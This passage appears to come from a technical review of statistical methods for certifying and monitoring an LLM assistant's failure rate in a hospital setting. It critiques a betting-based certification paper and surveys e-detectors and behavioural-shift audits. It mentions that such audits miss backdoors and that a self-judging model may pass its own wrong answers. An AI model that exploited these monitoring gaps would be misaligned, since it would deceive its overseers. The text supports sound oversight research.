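Each stream consists of 30 shuffled passes over the benchmark's test questions, so about 97% of the rounds are repeats. Repeated passes increase the wealth without adding evidence about new questions, as in the earlier example with 300 cases.

Repetition matters most for the GSM8K result at the 5% budget. The experiment divides a 10% error level among 15 thresholds, so a certificate requires a wealth of at least 150. With Khosravi and Huo's betting rule at this budget, each question the model passes raises the wealth by at most about 0.28%, so even a model that never failed would need about 1,810 questions. The benchmark has 1,055 test questions and about 260 calibration questions. If the program followed the published rule, no threshold could have received a certificate before some questions repeated.

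The 500-answer burn-in also leaves out much of the fresh data. On MedQA at a 20% budget, the method released 39.4% of answers, so releasing the first 500 takes about 1,270 questions. That is more than one full pass, so every question after the burn-in is a repeat. The hospital's contract covers those first 500 answers, and Khosravi and Huo cite the danger of an early cluster of failures as a reason for their method.

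The ten replications reorder the same verdicts, so they can't show how results would vary with other questions. Over 30 passes, the failure rate at any fixed threshold settles close to its rate on the question set. The experiment therefore mainly shows that the method found thresholds that were safe for those questions. In a separate check on MedQA, raising the error level from 5% to 20% changed the final failure rate by only about 0.02 percentage points.

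Khosravi and Huo also tried 11 different splits into calibration and test questions for three of the benchmarks. The final failure rate stayed below the budget every time, and on MedQA it ranged from 11.1% to 13.3% against a budget of 20%. The share of released answers varied much more, from 19.6% to 74.8% on ARC-Challenge.

### Five models updated during the run

The second experiment is closer to the hospital's situation. Khosravi and Huo used LoRA to fine-tune models on answers that had passed the verifier, updating the models after every 100 questions. They did this once for each of five model-benchmark pairs, generating 10,300 answers in total.

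| Benchmark | Answers generated | Failure budget | Failure rate, all answers | Answers released | Failure rate among them |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATH | 800 | 40% | 51.2% | 53.3% | 32.2% |
| MedQA | 2,000 | 25% | 28.7% | 52.0% | 19.8% |
| HEAD-QA | 4,000 | 30% | 28.5% | 90.9% | 27.2% |
| ARC-Challenge | 2,000 | 15% | 19.0% | 64.7% | 10.1% |
| CaseHOLD | 1,500 | 35% | 38.3% | 59.7% | 28.5% |

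The single-epoch method had no reported violations in 100 replications, 20 for each run, and released more than half of the answers in every run. In the four runs other than MATH, conformal risk control and *Learn then Test* had no violations either, so the single-epoch method's advantage there was that it released more answers. *Learn then Test* released between 14.2% and 62.0%.

The share of answers released depends heavily on the budget. On HEAD-QA, the method released 90.9% of answers at a 30% budget and none at 25%. At 30%, the model was already within the budget on average before the method withheld anything. On MATH, cutting the budget from 40% to 20% reduced the share released from 53.3% to 4.3%.

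The 100 replications come from only five training runs, whose answers Khosravi and Huo replayed in five shuffled passes. These passes make up the whole stream, so even the first one apparently doesn't keep the original order. Answers from early and late versions of the model are then mixed, which removes most of the drift that the experiment was meant to test.

If we count each training run as one independent trial, five trials without a violation are weak evidence. At 95% confidence they rule out only violation rates above about 45%, because 0.55^5 is about 5%. A hundred independent runs without a violation would have ruled out rates above 3%.

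An overall failure limit can also hide poor results on hard questions. In the MATH run, the limit was 40%, but the method released only 6% of answers to the hardest problems, and 49% of those failed. Khosravi and Huo present this as a success because the model failed on 74% of all the hardest problems. Both descriptions are accurate, but a user with a hard problem would want to know that the failure rate among released answers was 49%.

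### What counted as a violation

The MATH run uses a looser definition of a violation, counting a replication only if its running failure rate exceeds the budget plus the margin in Theorem 5.1. That margin shrinks roughly as one over the square root of the number of released answers. With the 40% budget, the highest running failure rate in any replication was 57.7%, but Khosravi and Huo counted no violations under this definition.

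They say they recorded this peak after the 500-answer burn-in. But the constants in the theorem's proof allow a margin of only about 8 percentage points after 500 released answers, short of the 17.7 needed.

Another result in the same table makes the count harder to explain. Khosravi and Huo recorded violations in 12 of 20 replications for a fixed-threshold method that never went above 44.4%. For a margin that shrinks in this way to allow an excess of 17.7 points and later forbid one of 4.4 points, the number of released answers must grow about sixteenfold. Starting from 500, it would have to reach about 8,000, but the stream has only 4,000 questions.

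So either the burn-in was much shorter than stated, or the two methods were not judged by the same rule. A shorter burn-in would be fairly harmless statistically, because large swings are normal after a few dozen answers, but it would still matter to a hospital whose contract makes no allowance for them.

### Sixteen reordered streams

In the third experiment, Khosravi and Huo sorted stored test questions by confidence score and rearranged them, for example with the easy ones first. They describe the resulting 16 settings as adversarial, although three use a random order. Twelve settings use MedQA, with budgets of 5%, 10% and 20%, and four use GSM8K with a 5% budget.

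The single-epoch method had no violations in 160 streams, compared with 36 for conformal risk control and 40 for *Learn then Test*. These counts don't show how severe the violations were. In one GSM8K setting, conformal risk control violated the budget in all ten replications, but its failure rate was 5.4%, just above the limit. The worst failure rate for *Learn then Test* was 31.8%, about what a user would get by releasing every MedQA answer.

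Khosravi and Huo's method released nothing in 9 of the 16 settings, so only 70 of its 160 streams tested whether released answers stayed within the budget. This contradicts the abstract's claim that the method avoided both violations and complete refusal in every setting. The first experiment had found no safe threshold on MedQA at budgets of 5% and 10%, which could account for eight of the nine refusals, but at least one must have come from a benchmark and budget at which the method had released answers before.

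Reordering also tests only one kind of change, in the mix of easy and hard questions over time. The stored answers and their scores stay the same, so a confident answer is as likely to be right as before. An update that makes the model confidently wrong would be more dangerous for the hospital, and none of these streams contains one.

### Checking only some of the answers

The variant for expensive verifiers reweights the verdicts on a random sample of answers. *Learn then Test* and conformal risk control don't need this reweighting after calibration, because they don't keep testing. *Anytime Safe PAC Efficient Reasoning* uses the same weighting to decide which queries can go to a cheaper model that skips long reasoning. Like Khosravi and Huo, it runs a separate betting test for each candidate threshold.

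Khosravi and Huo tried this on 200 mathematics problems with a 40% budget, using streams of 2,000 rounds and 20 replications.

| Share of answers checked | Answers released | Failure rate among them | Replications with a violation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 92.8% | 30.7% | 1 of 20 |
| 50% | 86.1% | 29.1% | 3 of 20 |
| 20% | 70.6% | 24.7% | 6 of 20 |
| 10% | 46.7% | 17.8% | 6 of 20 |

The average failure rate stayed within the budget, but violations became more common as checks became rarer. One replication violated the budget even with every answer checked, so the record of no violations applies only to the three main experiments.

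The theorem may still be correct. At an error level of 10%, it allows its bound to fail in up to 20% of streams, and at that rate six or more of 20 streams would fail about a fifth of the time. If Khosravi and Huo counted every crossing of the budget itself as a failure, the theorem would allow even more failures. They don't state which definition of failure they used here, and the cause of the increase is unclear.

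Another experiment used a language model instead of exact matching to judge answers. When every answer was checked, the first certificate came at round 23 on average, compared with round 70 for exact matching. If the budget was still 40% and the other settings were as published, a threshold can be certified within 23 rounds only if the judge marks at most one of the answers released at that threshold wrong. Exact matching marked about 31% of released answers wrong.

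The most likely explanation is that the judge, Qwen2.5-Math-7B, passed many wrong answers. The same model had apparently written them. Khosravi and Huo report the computing time saved by checking fewer answers with this judge, but not how often it agreed with exact matching. Until someone measures that agreement, the faster certificates are a reason to suspect the judge.

### Was the frontier stable?

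A single epoch suffices only if the failure rate never rises near the frontier. Khosravi and Huo looked for such rises in the MATH run, which had eight batches of 100 problems with a model update between batches. The accuracies were 47, 56, 43, 52, 40, 52, 48 and 52%. The estimated frontier dropped three times, and the estimated total slack was about 40 percentage points.

Exact stability did not hold in these estimates, but the batches are too small to show whether it held for the true accuracies. The standard error of each accuracy is about 5 points, so a difference between two batches has a standard error of about 7. The largest fall from one batch to the next, 13 points, is less than two standard errors. If the true accuracy had stayed at 48.75% throughout, eight batches would vary at least this much about a third of the time.

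Noise also inflates the total slack, because the total counts every apparent rise in the failure rate and ignores the falls. Even if the model never changed, batches of 100 would produce an average apparent slack of about 0.028 per update, which adds up to about 0.20 over seven updates and about 1.4 over a year of weekly updates. The noise is larger if the estimate uses only the answers near the frontier.

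Khosravi and Huo describe the total of 0.40 as consistent with slack that stays bounded. The total over any eight batches would be finite, so it can't show whether the slack levels off or grows with every update. They advise operators to track the total and, if it keeps growing, to lengthen the time between resets or allow for more drift. The advice to lengthen the time between resets is odd, since elsewhere they recommend more frequent resets for models that operators update more aggressively. With batches of this size, the total would keep growing even for a frozen model.

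The 0.40 figure is also not small. If it were real and the hospital used it as the allowance for drift, a 40% budget would become an 80% limit. Khosravi and Huo set the allowance to zero in their live runs. The HEAD-QA run, with 39 updates, would have been a better place to look for a trend than the MATH run, with seven.

### Other checks

Khosravi and Huo repeated the benchmark experiment with a DeepSeek model on MedQA and GSM8K and again found no violations. This is some evidence that the result doesn't depend on one way of training a model, but both experiments used the same design.

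The simulations avoid the problem of repeated questions because they draw new cases in every round. With a fixed frontier and a 30% budget, they produced no false certificates for grids of 10 to 100 thresholds in 50 streams of 3,000 rounds for each setting. This supports the basic test under conditions where the theorem clearly applies.

In the simulations, the average delay before a certificate also depended heavily on the choice of bet. With a fixed bet λ, it fell from 1,514 rounds at λ = 0.05 to 317 at λ = 0.50, while λ = 0.01 never produced a certificate. The running-average rule took 337 rounds, close to the best fixed bet. The rule therefore works well at a 30% budget, but it is far too cautious at 5%.

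In another simulation with a 10% failure budget, the researchers compared their method with CAP, which attaches prediction intervals to selected cases. Their method's failure rate was 1.7 to 3.4%, and CAP's was 9.2 to 9.9%. Both stayed within the budget, although the researchers call the lower rate an improvement. Their method released only 12.5 to 21.4% of answers, so a failure rate this far below the budget may simply mean that it withheld answers it could have released safely.

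Outside checks have already proved useful in this area. *Online Selective Conformal Prediction* (2025) found fundamental errors in the guarantees claimed for existing ways of choosing calibration data, and proposed replacements with new proofs. Khosravi and Huo have released their code and the summaries behind their tables, but not the raw results of each replication. An outside team would probably have to study the code and rerun the experiments to find out which definition of a violation each count uses.

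### A more decisive test

A better experiment would repeat the training as well as the replay. Each run would start from a new random seed, use every question once and keep the answers in their original order. At δ = 5%, the theorem's bound may fail in at most 10% of streams. Twenty-nine independent runs without a failure would support that limit at 95% confidence, since 0.9^29 is about 4.7%.

The experimenters should fix the budget, the margin and the definition of a violation before the first run, and count from the first released answer. They should also report breaches of the budget itself, which the hospital's contract prohibits. They could score all methods on the same stored answers, as in Gao's paired comparisons, as long as they don't shuffle or repeat the answers.

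A stability test would run each version of the model on a separate set of questions never used in training. With failure rates near 5%, about 4,000 released answers per version would reduce the standard error of the difference in failure rate between two versions to roughly half a percentage point. Some runs should include a deliberately harmful update that makes the model more confident in wrong answers. The single-epoch method would keep its certificates after such an update, and these runs would show how many failures it released before anyone noticed.

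The computing time seems manageable. The HEAD-QA run took 30.5 hours on one graphics processor for 4,000 questions and 39 updates, so 29 runs of that size would take about 885 hours, plus time for the stability tests. A 5% budget would require a better bet than the published one. With 15 thresholds and δ = 5%, the published bet needs more than 2,300 questions to certify even a model that never fails, which would leave little of each run for testing what happens after certification.

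## When certificates must be restarted or withdrawn

If the hospital can't assume that a safe threshold will stay safe, it can cancel its certificates at set times and earn new ones. It can also add an allowance for drift to the failure budget, or run a second test for a rise in the failure rate and withdraw the certificate if the test detects one.

### Resets on a schedule

Khosravi and Huo give a second version of their algorithm that resets all wealth and certificates at times fixed in advance, and each reset starts a new epoch. Restarting the 59-case test broke its guarantee because every attempt got the full error level. Here the error level shrinks from one epoch to the next. In epoch j, each of the m thresholds gets

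δ_j = 6δ/(π²mj²).

The m thresholds together use 6δ/(π²j²) in epoch j. Because 1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + … = π²/6, the total over all epochs is δ, however long the hospital continues.

The wealth needed for a certificate, 1/δ_j, grows with the square of the epoch number. With δ = 10% and 15 thresholds, it is about 247 in the first epoch and 24,700 in the tenth. The waiting time depends on the logarithm of the required wealth, which rises from 5.5 to 10.1, so a certificate in the tenth epoch takes about 84% longer than one in the first.

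Khosravi and Huo estimate that a restart takes roughly 100 to 400 rounds. They recommend epochs of 1,000 to 2,000 rounds for moderate shifts, and 200 to 500 rounds for models that operators update more aggressively. The table shows how much of each epoch remains once the assistant can release answers again.

| Epoch length | Left if re-certification takes 100 rounds | Left if it takes 400 rounds |
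|---|---|---|
| 200 rounds | 50% | Nothing |
| 500 rounds | 80% | 20% |
| 1,000 rounds | 90% | 60% |
| 2,000 rounds | 95% | 80% |

The waits also lengthen as the error level shrinks. A threshold that takes 400 rounds in the first epoch takes about 500 in the second, which fills a 500-round epoch. One that takes 100 rounds in the first epoch takes about 200 by the sixteenth.

Epochs of 100 to 400 rounds suit the generous budgets in Khosravi and Huo's experiments but are too short for the hospital's 5% limit. With their published bet and δ = 5%, a model that never fails needs about 2,240 questions to get a certificate in the first epoch, so even the longest epoch they recommend would end before the assistant had released an answer. With the best stake, a model that fails 2% of the time and releases every answer needs about 510 questions in the first epoch and 890 in the tenth, so a 2,000-round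 epoch would work.

If the contract has an end date, the hospital does better to divide δ equally among the certificates. With 52 weekly epochs, 15 thresholds and δ = 5%, each certificate then needs a wealth of 15,600, or a log wealth of about 9.7. Under the shrinking schedule, the required log wealth starts at 6.2 but averages 12.2 over the year.

### What a reset protects against

A reset limits how long an outdated certificate can stay in force. Suppose an update raises the failure rate from 1% to 20% in the middle of a 1,000-round epoch. The assistant releases about 100 failures before the next boundary. If the boundary coincides with the update, the assistant almost certainly releases none, because the new version needs its own certificate before it can release anything. The hospital chooses when to update, so it should place boundaries at its updates.

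The guarantee within an epoch still needs a condition on the frontier, the most permissive safe threshold. Khosravi and Huo's description of the algorithm allows the frontier to fall by up to one grid step during an epoch, but their theorem on false certificates requires that it not fall at all. The stricter condition is right, because if the hospital is using the frontier threshold and the frontier falls by one step, it is releasing answers at an unsafe threshold. The hospital could tolerate a one-step fall by always deploying one step below the most permissive certified threshold, but it would release fewer answers.

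The hospital may also reset early, for any reason, as long as each new epoch uses the next, smaller error level. Ville's inequality limits the chance of a false certificate in an epoch, given everything known when it starts, to that epoch's share of δ.

Khosravi and Huo suggest two warning signs for early resets. One is a running failure rate above the certified bound, which is slow to appear. If an update raises the failure rate from 1% to 20% after 1,000 rounds, and the bound includes the margin from the stitched formula, the running rate takes about 835 more rounds to cross the bound, and about 167 answers fail in that time. The other sign is a lasting rise of more than 20% in the Brier score, the average squared gap between the predicted probabilities and the outcomes. It may react sooner because it uses a sliding window, but it has no stated false-alarm rate.

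### Who can justify a drift allowance

A drift allowance lets the certificates stay in place but weakens the guarantee. Khosravi and Huo's bound adds the average allowance across epochs, weighted by the number of answers released in each. If one of ten equal-sized epochs has a 2-point allowance, the overall limit rises by only 0.2 points, but the assistant may still be failing 7% of the time during that epoch.

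They advise operators to start with an allowance of zero and raise it only when the estimated drift exceeds the confidence score's calibration error. They report that zero was enough in all their live runs. Given the slack they estimated in the MATH run, "enough" can mean only that they counted no violations.

Past updates are a weak basis for an allowance. Suppose none of the hospital's last 59 updates raised the failure rate by more than 2 points. If future updates resemble past ones, the hospital can conclude with 95% confidence that fewer than 5% of updates will raise it by more than that. But if the share were 5%, there would be a 93% chance of at least one such rise in the next 52 updates. The conclusion also depends on the hospital having measured each rise accurately, which takes thousands of answers per version.

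Testing each new version before installation is a better basis for a 2-point allowance. The hospital has to show that the version fails less than 7% of the time. With δ = 5% divided among 52 updates and the best stake, this takes about 265 fresh questions on average for a version that actually fails 2% of the time. Showing that the same version's failure rate is below 5% would take about 570.

The engineers who run the updates can therefore justify an allowance for changes in the model, but not for changes in users' questions. If patients start asking harder questions a month later, the test doesn't measure how the model performs on the new mix of questions. The other party to the contract also has to accept the higher limit, unless the hospital has kept a buffer below 5%.

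### A bet that the model has become unsafe

A monitor reverses the hypothesis. It assumes that the assistant is still safe in every round and collects evidence against this. Timans, Verma and colleagues (2025), in *On Continuous Monitoring of Risk Violations under Unknown Shift*, build such a test by betting on failures. In the hospital's terms, the wealth after n rounds is

W_n = ∏ (1 + λ_t(z_t − α)), with the product over t = 1, …, n,

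where z_t is 1 for a failure and 0 for a pass. If the conditional failure rate never exceeds α, the wealth has at most a δ chance of ever reaching 1/δ. The method makes no assumption about how the data shift.

Timans and colleagues run one bet for each threshold and discard a threshold when its wealth reaches 1/δ. The false-alarm guarantee holds over time for each threshold separately. It doesn't cover a strategy that keeps choosing among the surviving thresholds, so the hospital would have to divide δ among its 15 thresholds. They leave updating the model after an alarm to future work.

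A monitor's error level limits only false alarms, so a monitor that never sounds would meet any error level without detecting a single harmful change. The hospital therefore can't treat a month without an alarm as a certificate, whose error level limits false assurances. It also has to know the monitor's *detection delay*, the number of rounds between a harmful change and the alarm.

A bet that has run since launch can take a very long time to detect a rise in failures. Suppose the stake is set for a rise in the failure rate to 20%, so that each failure multiplies the wealth by 4 and each pass multiplies it by about 0.84. Over 1,000 rounds at a 1% failure rate, the log wealth falls to about −156. If an update then raises the failure rate to 20%, the log wealth takes about 1,140 rounds to reach ln 20, during which the assistant produces about 228 failures.

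### E-detectors

Shin, Ramdas and Rinaldo (2022), in *E-detectors*, solve this problem by starting a new bet in every round. An *e-detector* is a nonnegative score M that satisfies

E[M_τ] ≤ E[τ]

at every stopping time τ, as long as no change has occurred. If L_n is the multiplier for round n, the simplest version is

M_n = L_n(M_{n−1} + 1), with M_0 = 0.

The hospital adds one unit of wealth before each round, so if the assistant is safe, the hospital's expected wealth by round n is at most n. A bet that starts just after a bad update has no earlier losses to recover.

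This version is named after Shiryaev and Roberts. The other common version, CUSUM, replaces M_{n−1} + 1 with the larger of M_{n−1} and 1, so it keeps only the best of the bets. At the same alarm level, CUSUM can never raise the alarm sooner, because the sum of the bets is at least as large as the best one. Shin and colleagues recommend the sum when the data before the change are too irregular to calibrate a lower alarm level for CUSUM.

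If the alarm sounds when M reaches A, the average time to a false alarm is at least A rounds, because M_N is at least A at the time N of the alarm, so A ≤ E[M_N] ≤ E[N]. The rounds need not be independent or have the same failure rate.

Shin and colleagues demonstrate the method on eight seasons of Cleveland Cavaliers basketball results. They set A to 1,000 games, more than ten regular seasons, and looked for a rise in the average points difference from −1 or less to more than 1. The detector raised an alarm during the 2014–15 season, after LeBron James returned to the team.

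### Two ways to count false alarms

A bound on the average time to a false alarm is a weaker guarantee than a bound on the probability of ever raising one. Monitors that are *anytime-valid* in the strict sense provide the stronger guarantee. *Anytime-Valid Monitoring of Robust Stochastic Models* (2026) defines a monitor as valid at a given level if its probability of ever raising a false alarm is at most that level under every process consistent with the model it checks.

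Suppose the hospital handles 1,000 questions a week and sets A to 10,000. If the failure rate stayed at exactly 5%, the hospital might have a false alarm about every ten weeks. By the argument above, stopped at round n, the chance of a false alarm within the first n rounds is at most n/A, or 10% for the first week. Over several years, a false alarm may be nearly certain. At a failure rate of 1%, false alarms would be much rarer.

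With the bet tuned to 20%, the average delay after the bad update is at most about 76 rounds, during which about 15 answers fail. Raising A to 52,000, which corresponds to about one false alarm a year, adds only about 12 rounds to this bound.

Instead, the hospital can limit the lifetime chance of a false alarm by giving the bets smaller starting amounts that add up to at most 1. Shin and colleagues note that the delay then typically grows with the logarithm of the time before the change. If the bet that starts in round j gets 6/(π²j²) and the error level is 5%, the bound on the average delay is about 134 rounds for a change after round 1,000 and about 200 for one after round 100,000. For a contract with no end date, the average-time version seems better if a false alarm does little harm.

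Small changes are much harder to detect. A bet tuned to 20% grows in the long run only if the failure rate is above about 11%, so it would usually take a long time to detect a rise to 7%. The hospital can average two e-detectors, one tuned to 20% and one to 7%, because the average is also an e-detector. The average delay is then at most about 81 rounds for a rise to 20% and 2,700 for a rise to 7%.

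### Comparing two versions of a model

An evaluator can also compare the current model directly with the version that she approved. Richter, He and colleagues (2024), in *An Auditing Test To Detect Behavioral Shift in Language Models*, need only the ability to send prompts to both. A scoring function rates each answer between 0 and 1, for example for toxicity. A small neural network, φ, then learns to tell the two models' scores apart. For scores b from the old model and b′ from the new one, the wealth is multiplied by

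(1 + φ(b) − φ(b′)) / e^ε,

where ε is the tolerated difference. They measure the difference between the models by the largest average gap φ(b) − φ(b′) that any allowed network could produce. If it is at most ε, the expected numerator is at most 1 + ε, which is no more than e^ε, so the bet is not favourable. The network trains only on earlier batches, which makes it predictable.

Richter and colleagues fine-tuned three open models to remove their safety training and saved ten versions of each. Their test compared two sets of answers, using up to 2,000 samples at an error level of 5%. It detected even the Llama 3 versions closest to the original in almost 80% of repetitions. When both sets of answers came from the same model, fewer than 5% of tests raised an alarm.

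The tolerance ε was based on how far the scores moved when only the sampling settings or the prompt style changed. With ε set from prompt style, the test distinguished Llama 3 from a multilingual model on translation in nearly all runs after 100 samples. The multilingual model translated better, with an average quality score of 0.297 against Llama 3's 0.168. An alarm therefore means that behaviour has changed, and the change may be an improvement.

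The hospital could use this test after each update by scoring an answer 1 if the assistant would release it and the check would flag it, and 0 otherwise. The test would also detect a change in the confidence score even if the answers stayed the same. Richter and colleagues acknowledge that it would still miss a backdoor, a harmful behaviour that appears only with a rare trigger. If the evaluator always compares against last week's version, each of a series of small deteriorations could stay within ε, so she should keep the approved version as the baseline.

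### Monitors for models in use

Several other monitors are designed to detect harm rather than change of any kind. *Monitoring Risks in Test-Time Adaptation* (2025), which covers models that adapt while in use, builds on a test by Podkopaev and Ramdas. That test compares an anytime-valid lower bound on the average risk so far with the risk on the original data. *Prediction-Powered Risk Monitoring of Deployed Models for Detecting Harmful Distribution Shifts* (2026) also tracks the average risk since deployment.

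Such an average reacts slowly after a long good record. In the 1%-to-20% example, a monitor that compares it with 5% can't correctly raise an alarm until 267 rounds after the update. GLIDE takes its evidence in batches. With weekly batches and 1,000 questions a week, for example, a bad version could give up to 1,000 answers before anyone looks.

In *When Your Model Stops Working*, Farran (2026) monitors whether a model's predicted probabilities still match the outcomes. On a standard set of simulated drifts, the method detected changes about as often as the strongest alternatives, but took much longer to detect local drift. *WATCH* aims to adapt to mild shifts and raise an alarm only for harmful ones.

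The judge can drift too. If the hospital replaces its rule-based check with a language model, an update to that model can suddenly make the assistant look better or worse. *Who Drifted* (2026) develops an anytime-valid test to distinguish changes in the judge from changes in the assistant, and compares it with common practice. A rolling test at the 5% level, repeated after every observation, gave false alarms on 75% of streams without drift in one dataset and 67% in another. Page–Hinkley, a classical method, kept false alarms low after calibration but detected a slightly more lenient judge in only 8% and 40% of cases. The anytime-valid test needed no calibration data and was faster on the changes that Page–Hinkley found. For example, it detected a synthetic shift after 120 observations, compared with 295 for Page–Hinkley.

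### Monitors that never stop firing

*When the Martingale Never Stops Firing* (Han and Qu, 2026) tested an anytime-valid monitor on five real series, including electricity use, traffic and weather. The monitor tracked the errors of a filter that continually corrected a frozen model's forecasts. Each alarm made the filter adapt more aggressively. The monitor's guarantee requires exchangeable error scores.

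If the guarantee applied, an error level of 5% would mean that on average at most about 7 of the 135 runs on uncorrupted data had an alarm. All 135 did, and many had hundreds. The software itself was sound, since it raised an alarm in at most 1 of 60 runs on artificial exchangeable scores. But when Han and Qu fed the complete system artificial data with no drift, all 60 runs had alarms. The system's own scores therefore broke the exchangeability assumption even without drift, though the experiment doesn't show which part of the system was responsible. E-detectors used in place of the monitor also raised alarms in all 135 runs, even with A set to 100,000.

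The response to the alarms did more damage than the alarms themselves. During one difficult stretch of the weather series, repeated alarms kept the filter in its aggressive mode, and one forecasting model's peak error was 12 times as large as without the monitor. For the other two models, the corrections ran out of control in all six runs. Han and Qu traced these runaway corrections mainly to one part of the response, which partly reset the filter's estimate of its own uncertainty. The failure also occurred only when the full outcome arrived immediately. With outcomes delayed by 96 steps, none of nine runs failed this way.

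The hospital's monitor requires much weaker assumptions. Its verdicts may depend on one another, provided that the conditional failure rate stays at or below 5% in every round. If the assistant fails on 1% of night-time questions and 7% of daytime ones, with equal traffic, its average failure rate is 4%, yet the monitor may raise repeated alarms during the day. These alarms would correctly indicate that the daytime rate is above 5%, but they would be of little use for a contract about the overall failure rate. The hospital could avoid many of them by testing against a higher rate, such as 8%, but the monitor would then detect smaller deteriorations later or not at all.

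Han and Qu recommend publishing the number of alarms on clean data alongside any claim of anytime validity. The hospital should count these alarms by running the monitor on a frozen version of the assistant for a few weeks, before alarms have any effect.

### One update, three remedies

Suppose the assistant has one threshold, releases every answer and has held a certificate while failing 1% of the time. The table compares what happens after the next update when the budget and error level are both 5%. The resets use the best stake for a model that fails 1% of the time. The monitor is the average of the two e-detectors with A = 10,000, and its figures are upper bounds on averages.

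| Remedy | Rate stays at 1% | Rate rises to 7% | Rate rises to 20% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reset at the update | No answers for about 200 questions | Almost certainly no releases | Almost certainly no releases |
| Allowance of 2 points | No interruption | Releases continue within the 7% limit | Releases continue, and the limit no longer holds |
| Monitor | No interruption, apart from rare false alarms | 2,700 rounds and 190 failures before the alarm | 81 rounds and 16 failures before the alarm |

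For planned updates, the reset is the safest remedy, and the hospital can do it without interrupting service. The old version can keep answering patients while the new one answers the same questions in the background. The verifier checks both, and the hospital switches when the new version has its own certificate. This roughly doubles the computing and checking.

The hospital also needs the monitor because unplanned changes, such as a new mix of questions, leave no obvious moment for a reset. After an alarm, the hospital should withdraw the certificate and start the next epoch, which has a smaller error level. If the alarm comes soon after an update, the hospital can also return to the previous version while it investigates, so that a false alarm does little harm. If the questions have changed, the previous version may be no safer, and the hospital should withhold the assistant's answers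 until the assistant has a new certificate.
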